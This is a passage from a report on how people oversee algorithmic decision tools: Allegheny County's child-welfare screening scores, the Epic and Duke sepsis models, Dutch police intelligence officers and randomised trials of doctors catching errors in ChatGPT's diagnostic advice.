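The screeners developed their own theories about how the tool worked. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) studied how they used it day to day. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), staff had received minimal information about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways, and played a collaborative "game" to learn more about it.

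Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. One caseworker had a report about a family with many earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public mental health services, predicted a high score, and got a 20 from the tool. The caseworker still wanted to dismiss the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Another caseworker decided to override a low score for a girl whose mother was allegedly withholding her psychiatric medicine, because the allegation was serious and resembled an earlier one.

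Both caseworkers knew something about how the tool failed. Staff believed it gave too little weight to the new allegation and too much to a family's past contact with public services. They had gained this rough technical understanding by comparing scores with cases they understood, and it was not always right. One caseworker said families on welfare scored higher than similar families with private insurance, but according to county documents, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 per cent of families. A supervisor pointed out that the staff could still be right in practice, because families on welfare may also have more of the other records that raise a score.

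These interviews took place more than three years after the fault ended, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. They are therefore a plausible but indirect guide to how screeners thought in 2016 and 2017.

Child-welfare workers' complaints about a tool can also be too convenient. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. That explanation is true of every score, including the correct ones, so, like Lavingia's warning about his contract script, it doesn't help anyone decide which outputs to distrust.

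### What overriding did not fix

The screeners' overrides protected some children from the fault, but the wrong scores continued until December 2017. None of the studies describes a screener reporting a pattern of false zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of inputs might have led staff to the fault, which implies that staff had not found it. A screener who sees one odd score has no particular reason to suspect the database, especially if odd scores are common. Finding the fault required comparing many displayed scores with recalculated ones. Hospitals face the same difficulty with errors that no single case reveals.

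An override is not necessarily an improvement. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool was better than the screeners at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict. By that standard, some overrides of correct scores were mistakes. But staff said they were judging other things, including whether a child was in danger now. For example, a child already in custody may well have a high chance of a future foster placement, yet the county may have no reason to send an investigator.

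The standard is also unreliable. The county is much more likely to remove a child from a family it has investigated, so a decision to investigate can help cause the removal that makes it look correct. When screeners dismiss a report against the tool's advice, nobody can observe what an investigation would have found.

### The effect on Black and white families

The clearest benefit of the screeners' independence concerned race. Cheng and colleagues compared their decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family that scored 15 or more:

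| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Screeners with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

The size of the tool's gap depends on the cut-off, and a cut-off of 15 produces one of the largest gaps. But the tool's gap was wider than the screeners' at every cut-off the researchers tried from 10 to 20. GroupLens (2022), a research lab, used numbers from an extended analysis in a blog post with the same title as the paper, and still credited the staff with reducing the disparity.

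Most staff had not set out to narrow the gap; one supervisor called it "not the intention, just the outcome". Staff discounted old convictions and long histories with public agencies when these seemed irrelevant to the child's safety, and Black families in the county had more of that history. Some caseworkers did consciously adjust for biased reporting. One said many of the reports about Black families were "bogus".

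Fogliato and colleagues also found a smaller gap with screeners using the tool than with the tool alone, 9 points compared with 15. But the gap was already 9 points before the tool was introduced. So the screeners kept the tool from widening the disparity, though there is less evidence that the screeners and the tool together narrowed it. Even equal investigation rates would not prove that the decisions were right, because the need for help may differ between groups.

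### Later versions and evaluations

The county replaced the first version of the tool in late 2018. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool now estimates the chance of safety problems serious enough that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use and as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement for it.

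Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises an evaluation of the newer version that Stanford University researchers did for the county. They compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 reported before any tool existed. Staff investigated more high-risk families and fewer low-risk ones, and the share of children removed from home within six months fell. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 32 per cent, but this was not statistically significant. The pandemic and other changes in county policy make it hard to attribute any of these changes to the tool. The evaluation also measured the combined effect of tool, policy and staff, so it can't show how well screeners now catch a wrong score.

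A randomised trial in Colorado gives better evidence about the combination. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that teams using a similar tool there heard the full report read aloud, looked at the score, and then talked until they agreed. Teams with access to the score were less likely to investigate high-scoring families than teams without it, and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. Even so, the trial found possible benefits, including fewer repeat allegations and smaller racial disparities. A team can apparently benefit from a score without moving its decisions towards it, perhaps because having the score lets people concentrate on what it leaves out.

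*Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records a 2023 analysis in which the American Civil Liberties Union found that the Allegheny tool gave higher risk scores to households with disabled residents. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a highly critical account of such tools, reports that a federal inquiry into disability discrimination had been open since 2022 and had published no findings by July 2026. A screener might correct an inflated score for one disabled parent, but could not tell from that case whether the tool inflates scores for disabled parents in general.

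The same account describes a $6 million federal programme, open for applications until July 2026, to pilot predictive tools in child welfare, including at hotlines. Agencies that adopt a tool will start, as Allegheny did, with staff who learned to judge reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubted whether screeners hired later would do as well, and suggested new staff might need training in reading the original records themselves.

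## Hospital sepsis alerts and the staff who interpret them

Call screeners in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores without finding the database fault that produced them. This problem is harder for hospitals that use software to predict sepsis, because doctors have no alert to override when the software misses a case. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors miss cases because the early symptoms are vague.

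Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the medical records software they buy from Epic Systems. Duke University's hospital built its own tool, Sepsis Watch, and assigned a small group of nurses to pass its warnings to doctors.

### What Michigan found in 38,455 hospital stays

Epic released its model in 2018. A statistical formula turns items from a patient's record into a risk score, which the software recalculates every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Michigan's alert threshold was a score of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. The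 published counts, with the gaps filled by subtraction, look like this:

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and missed the other two thirds, which gave it a sensitivity (the share of real cases flagged) of 33 per cent. It flagged 6,971 patients in total, so its positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who had sepsis) was 12 per cent, and staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they re-examined patients at every high score, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have needed to evaluate 109 patients per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis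 Prediction Model*.

The absence of an alert was also weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. About one in 18 patients without an alert had it, compared with one in 15 patients overall.

Doctors were already treating most of the cases the model caught. Only 183 of these 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients who triggered an alert.

The study also reported the area under the curve (AUC), a measure of accuracy that does not depend on the alert threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to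 0.83.

### Why the vendor's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, a physician and data researcher who helped lead the study, gave two reasons in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes do late or not at all. Singh thought Epic had chosen a definition of little use to patients, though he did not accuse it of miscalculating.

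*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later University of Michigan study of 77,000 patients on how the timing of the model's scores affected its accuracy. The model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62 per cent when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they used only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, which they do when they suspect a serious infection. The researchers concluded that the model was probably picking up the doctors' own suspicions from the record.

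This explanation needed both engineering and medical knowledge. An engineer could see that antibiotic orders improved the predictions, and a doctor knew that an antibiotic order means somebody is already worried. But even without knowing the cause, anyone with the stored scores, a sound definition of sepsis and some statistical training could have found that the model missed 67 per cent of cases.

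### What a doctor at the bedside could see

A doctor whose patient deteriorates without an alert may not think about the software at all. Even a doctor who counted the missed cases would learn very little about the tool. Suppose a doctor treats five patients with sepsis in a year. A tool that misses two thirds of cases would miss at least three of the five about 80 per cent of the time. A much better tool, which misses 40 per cent of cases, would do so about 32 per cent of the time. Three misses would be a reason to suspect the tool, but they could easily be bad luck.

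Staff notice false alarms much more easily than missed cases, because each false alarm interrupts somebody. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. Bedside staff can therefore help correct a tool that alerts too often, but they will naturally ask for fewer alerts, and raising the threshold to reduce alerts makes the model miss more cases.

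Epic told Fierce Healthcare that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and all its inputs. The original model was a fairly simple kind of regression, so a statistician could have understood how it worked in an afternoon. But studying the formula would not have revealed the miss rate, which also depends on the patients. The only way to learn it is to compare scores with outcomes.

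### Epic's reply and its new version

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the tool. It said Michigan's threshold suited a rapid-response team that wanted to flag more patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would want a higher one. This partly answers the complaint about false alarms, but a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which use of the model was associated with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Deaths are the sort of outcome that matters most, but an association doesn't prove that the alerts saved anyone.

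Epic had started work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It released version 2 in August 2022. The new version uses a more complex method and Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before clinical use.

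The largest independent test so far covers 227,091 hospital visits. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed version 2 at four health systems, all of which had tuned it on their own data. At each one they looked for the threshold that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Threshold needed | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
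|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

Version 2 outperformed the original everywhere. On the same patients, the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did only slightly worse when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. The original had done worst on those scores.

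The thresholds in the table are the best argument for local testing. Epic recommends starting with a threshold of 25. At Michigan, that setting would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases, while at Emory it would have caught more, but with extra false alarms. No doctor could have guessed this difference from the patients on one ward, nor could Epic's engineers without each hospital's data.

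Two weaknesses remain in the 2026 results. Staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. The researchers also defined sepsis with an automated test that requires a clinician to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so the study leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, including any the tool also missed.

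Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, tested version 2 without local tuning and without showing staff the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), analysed the same hospital stays in two ways. The AUC was 0.86 when patients were judged by their highest score, and 0.62 when the scores were judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hourly analysis found about 24 false alerts for every true one.

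Part of the gap comes from how long people stay in hospital. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so the software had little time to give them a misleadingly high score. The per-patient method also ignores false alerts that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff, so an early false alert could silence a later correct one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53.

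The lack of tuning may partly explain the low hourly figure, because the four tuned systems in the 2026 study scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on a similar measure. A hospital that commissions a test still has to choose between the hourly and per-patient figures. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, while the per-patient figure may suit a hospital that wants a list of patients to check once a day.

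### How Duke built Sepsis Watch

Emergency doctors and other frontline clinicians at Duke proposed a sepsis project in October 2015. The hospital's leaders assembled a team of clinicians, statisticians, data scientists and engineers, and the tool went live in the emergency department on 5 November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the work. Several of the builders and nurses involved co-wrote the paper, so they know the project well but are not independent judges of it.

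Clinicians made many of the decisions that a software vendor would normally make. They settled on a working definition of sepsis. They wanted few false alarms and cared less about seeing why the model had flagged a patient, because the treatment is much the same whatever the cause. An earlier warning system at Duke had worn out ward staff with alerts without improving patients' outcomes, so the clinicians proposed sending the new warnings to rapid-response nurses, who already travelled around the hospital to help patients in trouble.

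The system worked in this order:

1. Every five minutes the software checked which patients already met the criteria for sepsis, and every hour a neural network estimated the risk for everyone else.
2. A rapid-response nurse reviewed these patients on a tablet.
3. The nurse phoned an emergency doctor about every patient who had sepsis or was at high risk.
4. If the doctor confirmed the need for treatment, the nurse moved the patient to a treatment list and tracked whether staff completed each step on time.

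Before launch the team ran the software silently for three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. They agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and another seven were at high risk.

This design exposed some errors that an ordinary alert would not. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis appeared on black cards, and those at high risk appeared on red ones. If a patient had a black card but had never had a red one, a nurse could presumably tell that the tool had predicted sepsis too late or not at all. The nurse would also see far more of the tool's warnings than any single doctor, though still not enough to calculate an error rate.

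Despite its shared design, Duke's Sepsis Watch used antibiotic orders and blood tests as inputs, as Epic's model did, because the team had found that these inputs improved its performance. Sepsis Watch could therefore also have tended to pick up doctors' existing suspicions. That may have done less harm at Duke, where the nurses also followed up on treatment that doctors had started but not finished, a task for which a late warning is still useful.

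### The nurses' unplanned work

The plan gave the rapid-response nurses a tablet, a list of patients and a telephone, but it did not prepare them for how much persuasion the calls would take. They had to tell doctors, who ranked above them, that a computer had flagged the doctors' own patients for possible sepsis, and do so without giving offence. Elish and Watkins studied the project for two years and found, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), that the tool disrupted relationships between staff and that the nurses did most of the work of mending them. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that hospitals and engineers tend to overlook it and undervalue the people who do it.

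Dina Sarro, a nurse practitioner on the project, described in the article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* how some doctors responded to the warnings with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the software had flagged a patient, she said, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The nurses got round this partly by using what they knew about the doctors, including the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. PS News (2023) adds that they had to navigate workplace politics.

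They also changed the system. Under the original plan, they phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass messages to the bedside nurses. This didn't work well, so they began calling the bedside nurses directly. They also made a paper form to record what the app could not, and the developers then added some of the form's functions to the next version of the app.

A go-between's job is to carry knowledge between a tool's builders and the people who act on its output. Duke's nurses did this better for the builders than for the doctors. They could tell the builders what went wrong in practice. They could also tell a doctor which patient needed attention, but not how the model had reached its score, and because the model was a neural network, the builders might not have been able to explain that either. The nurses mostly added domain expertise, time to look at each warning, and a working relationship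 with the doctors that made a phone call harder to ignore than an alert on a screen.

### Whether patients did better

Sendak and colleagues do not report how patients fared after the tool went live. Between March and August 2018, before the launch, 51 per cent of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours, and 9 per cent died in hospital. The team planned to compare these figures with later ones. They considered a randomised trial, but worried that nurses trained to use the tool would carry their new habits over to the comparison group.

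A before-and-after comparison could not easily separate the model's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Duke trained its nurses in sepsis, opened a direct line between them and the emergency doctors, and sent staff weekly reports on unfinished treatment. Any of these might help patients even if the predictions were useless. That possibility matters a great deal to a hospital thinking of buying the software without hiring the nurses, though it may not matter to one that only wants fewer deaths.

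There is more evidence on accuracy. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch in a community setting, and Wong and colleagues note in the 2026 study that its published accuracy is generally higher than that of Epic's version 2. Neither study compared the two tools on the same patients, and a more accurate score does not guarantee that patients live longer. The 2026 study did not measure the effect of Epic's alerts on deaths either.

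### Go-betweens in the Dutch police

Go-betweens worked less well for the Dutch police than for Duke, so they may not be a good general remedy. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, studied intelligence officers whose job was to explain an algorithm's crime predictions to police managers. The officers could not see how the algorithm reached its predictions, and over time they began to substitute their own judgement for the predictions instead of just passing them on.

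That could have been an improvement. Allegheny's screeners also put their own judgement ahead of a score, often with good results. But a manager who thinks he is getting a tested prediction when he is getting an officer's opinion can't weigh it properly, and nobody can tell from the results whether the algorithm works. The police would then be relying on an officer's untested forecasts when they could have tested the algorithm's.

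Duke's nurses had the same gap in their knowledge, and Sarro's answer to the doctors shows how tempting it would be to make up a plausible explanation. The hospital was probably protected against this because a doctor had to confirm each case independently and laboratory results often showed within hours whether the diagnosis was right. Police get slower and less clear feedback. If officers patrol a street and no burglary follows, the prediction may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented one.

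An organisation can reduce the risk by storing the tool's output alongside the go-between's advice and comparing both with what happened. Duke already kept its risk scores in a database. This comparison is a form of validation, so an organisation with a go-between still needs someone to count errors.

### Local testing and who can afford it

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance asking hospitals to assess AI tools for risk and keep monitoring them in use. The 2026 study of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model also recommends that every hospital validate the tool locally, and notes that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without doing so. More than 100 health care organisations still used Epic's original model in August 2025.

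The VA has recently had the same problem with newer software. Its Inspector General found that clinicians were using chatbots with no feedback loop and no way to detect patterns of error, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. The department could not identify which patient records the chatbots had helped write, so it could not go back and check them. It accepted the Inspector General's recommendations. Until it can identify those records, a clinician may correct a mistake in one summary while the same mistake goes unnoticed in others.

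Building a tool as Duke did is beyond most hospitals. Sendak and colleagues estimate the effort at about 8,000 hours of staff time, or four people working full-time for a year, without counting the students and trainees who helped. They think academic medical centres are best placed to do it. Testing a purchased tool takes much less work, since the software has already stored the scores, but the hospital still needs someone who can define sepsis from messy records and analyse the results. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study urged health systems to pay for data scientists for this purpose.

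Even with enough money, a small hospital would see too few sepsis cases to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely. A hospital with 3,000 stays a year and sepsis in 3.3 per cent of them, the average across the four systems in the 2026 study, would see about 100 cases a year. If the tool caught 60 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anything from 50 to 70 per cent. With Michigan's 2,552 cases, the uncertainty was only about two points either way. A small hospital could use a bigger one's results, but they might not apply, because the thresholds in those four systems ranged from 14 to 37. It would do better to pool its cases with hospitals that treat similar patients and order tests in similar ways, though it would need an analyst to identify them.

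## Doctors trained to spot AI errors

Duke's nurses could not explain to doctors why the software had flagged a patient. A hospital could try to fill such gaps with a course on how AI tools work and fail, which a doctor can take in a few days. Under EU law, people who oversee high-risk systems are already expected to have suitable training.

Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan have run three randomised trials with doctors who had all taken a course of this kind. The doctors still did considerably worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. The trials included no untrained doctors for comparison, so nobody knows how much worse the doctors would have done without the course.

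### Good advice and bad advice

The doctors worked on clinical vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient's symptoms, history, examination and test results. They had about 75 minutes for up to six cases. Graders marked each answer against an expert rubric that gave credit for plausible diagnoses, weighing the evidence on each, and sensible next steps.

| Trial | Doctors | What differed between the groups | Difference in score (points) | 95% confidence interval |
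|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58 | ChatGPT and the usual sources, or the usual sources alone | +27.5 | 22.8 to 32.2 |
| Second | 44 | Advice with planted errors, or without them | −14.0 | −19.7 to −8.3 |
| Third | 72 | A warning signal beside the advice, or none | +7.6 | 1.4 to 13.9 |

(The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.)

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. It enrolled 60 doctors, and 58 finished. All had completed 20 hours of training, which according to LUMS covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong. Doctors who could consult the OpenAI model GPT-4o scored 71.4 per cent on average, compared with 42.6 per cent for those with only the usual sources. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

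GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it (95% CI 5.5 to 17.5). Some doctors must have rejected good advice, asked for it badly or not asked at all. The doctors still outscored the model in 31 per cent of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, the computer scientist who led the research, said these involved red flags and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. On average, the trained doctors couldn't tell in advance which cases those were, though a doctor who could would outscore both the model and the unaided doctors.

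The second trial tested oversight more directly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training could consult GPT-4o's recommendations for six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The registered plan, LUMS's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but serious errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. The doctors did not have to read the advice, but about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

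Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same correct advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points.

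The preprint attributes this loss to automation bias, but the trial can't establish that because it had no group working without ChatGPT. The bad advice may have led doctors away from diagnoses they would have reached alone, which is automation bias, or it may only have failed to provide the help that good advice would have given. On the cases with planted errors, the doctors probably scored around 60 per cent, while the unaided doctors in the first trial averaged 43 per cent. This comparison is weak because the two trials had different participants and may have used cases of different difficulty, but it leaves open the possibility that doctors with wrong advice did no worse than doctors with no advice.

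### Whether the course helped

To measure the effect of the training, researchers would need to give correct AI advice to some trained and some untrained doctors, and flawed advice to the rest. If the course made doctors better overseers, flawed advice would harm the performance of the trained doctors less. The Lahore trials varied access to the model, the quality of its advice and the presence of a warning, but not the training. Doctors who complete a 20-hour course on AI may also be keener on it than their colleagues, which could make them either better at using it or too willing to trust its advice.

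An earlier American trial, run in late 2023, did not require any AI training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors in the trial scored 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without one, which was no clear gain. The Pakistani doctors, who took the course, gained 27 points, but the course may not explain why their gain was larger. The American doctors did far better without the model than the Pakistani doctors did, so they had less room to improve, and they were using an older model. Even if the course explains part of the difference, it may have taught doctors to get more out of good advice without making them any better at rejecting bad advice.

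There is reason to expect only modest benefits, because doctors can learn from a general course that language models make things up, but not which of today's recommendations is wrong. The planted errors were medical ones that participants were supposed to be able to recognise, so most doctors who missed them probably had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it.

More years in medicine seem to offer some protection. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that readers rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

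| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly affected accuracy when the AI's suggestions were correct, but when they were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. Even so, the most experienced readers got more than half of those ratings wrong. A hospital that chooses overseers by how well they perform with a reliable tool could therefore easily overlook the people best able to reject wrong suggestions.

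### A traffic light beside the advice

Software might be able to flag the recommendations that doctors should doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in the third Lahore trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two trained doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of them contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it is fallible. The other was a rating of each recommendation, shown with a coloured light.

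According to the registered plan, published by LUMS, the light worked like this:

1. Three language models each stated how confident they were in the recommendation.
2. The software averaged the three ratings.
3. It showed red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but short of 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher. The interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or about as large as the loss in the second trial. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues. The light is the more plausible cause, because the accuracy figure was the same for every case and doctors could not have used it to identify which three to distrust.

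The trial may also overstate how well the light works. The plan lists the three raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 also gave the advice being rated. This probably mattered little in the trial, because researchers had inserted the errors and GPT-5.1 was not especially likely to rate them highly. But GPT-5.1 may well rate its own mistakes highly, and models from other companies may make the same mistakes. The light would then be green, or close to it, beside a wrong recommendation.

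Reassuring doctors about a model's answer can be harmful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions first unaided and then with a language model that cited sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched answers 34 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 per cent of the time with one. But when the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 92 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and only 35 per cent of the time with one. The doctors rated whether a source supported an answer, so some of these differences may reflect how convincing the answer already seemed. Even so, a hospital adding a warning signal should count how often the signal reassures doctors about wrong advice,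 as well as how often it catches errors.

### A heart-sound tool that got steadily worse

The Lahore doctors had to find errors scattered among good advice. An overseer may also have to notice that a tool has stopped working. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 participants in Germany, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, but had edited its advice to be right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

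Participants classified 81 per cent of the first ten recordings correctly and 58 per cent of the last ten. With only two possible answers, guessing would give 50 per cent. Anyone who had realised that the advice on the last ten was always wrong could have scored 100 per cent by giving the opposite answer.

Few realised anything was wrong. Afterwards, six of the 48 said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and the number rose only to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes. The researchers had intended an extra clue in the last ten recordings, where the on-screen picture of the sound didn't match the audio.

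A single disagreement with the tool is hard to interpret. Suppose a doctor working without help is right eight times out of ten, whether or not the tool is right. The doctor would disagree with a 90 per cent accurate tool on about three recordings in ten, with a 60 per cent accurate one on about four, and with a 50 per cent accurate one on five. That change is too small for anyone to confidently diagnose a fault. In the last block, however, the doctor would disagree on eight recordings in ten, which should have been noticeable.

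Many participants seem to have blamed themselves. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the advice, so the researchers could track how well they did alone. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same, but their confidence in it fell sooner than their trust in the tool did. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the tool's stated accuracy of 96 per cent led people to doubt their own hearing. The third Lahore trial also gave doctors an accuracy figure, in the hope of making them more cautious. Such a figure describes how the tool performed in testing, and becomes misleading if the tool later breaks.

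Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the doctor and the tool together should beat the tool alone, or at least do no worse than the doctor alone. When the tool was most accurate, participants failed the first standard because they scored below its 90 per cent. In the later blocks they beat the tool but failed the second standard, because they did worse than they had without advice. This is much clearer evidence of harm than the second Lahore trial provides, because the researchers measured how the same people performed unaided.

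The experiment is a limited test of trained overseers. Participants learned how the system displayed heart sounds and what data it had supposedly been trained on, but nobody taught them to look for malfunctions, and they had no patient to examine. Real faults may develop more slowly or affect only some patients, which would make them harder to notice.

### Judging first

A popular remedy for automation bias is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This should make them examine the evidence properly and give them something to compare the machine's advice with. Allegheny County's caseworkers worked in this order, and they often disregarded wrong scores.

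Judging the heart sounds before seeing the tool's advice did not help. Over the whole experiment the two groups performed about equally well, but in the last block those who judged first got 52 per cent correct, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. Those who judged first had changed some of their correct answers to match the tool.

The results may differ from Allegheny's because caseworkers there had other evidence to consult. A caseworker who doubted a score could go back to the family's records or to what the caller had said. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could only replay the same recording, and a doctor who has heard a faint murmur once and been told it isn't there may well hear nothing the second time. If so, judging first is more likely to help when the overseer can get more evidence, for example by ordering a test, than when they can only look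 at the same evidence again. Caseworkers also did not make the final decision, which probably made it easier for them to let their first recommendation stand.

### From vignettes to patients

In the Allegheny and sepsis research, nobody could be sure what the right decision was. Researchers who plant errors know which advice is wrong and can assign it at random. The Lahore trials are therefore good evidence that wrong advice lowers trained doctors' scores compared with right advice.

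The trials are much weaker evidence of how often AI errors mislead doctors in a hospital. In the second trial, doctors in the flawed-advice group saw an error in half of their cases. If a tool were wrong in one case out of 20 and each error lowered the score for that case by the same 28 points, the average score would fall by about 1.4 points instead of 14. That is small compared with the 27 points that a tool added in the first trial. But one missed heart attack may matter more than many slightly better treatment plans. Doctors also tend to check less carefully when errors are rare, so each error could do more damage than it did in the trial.

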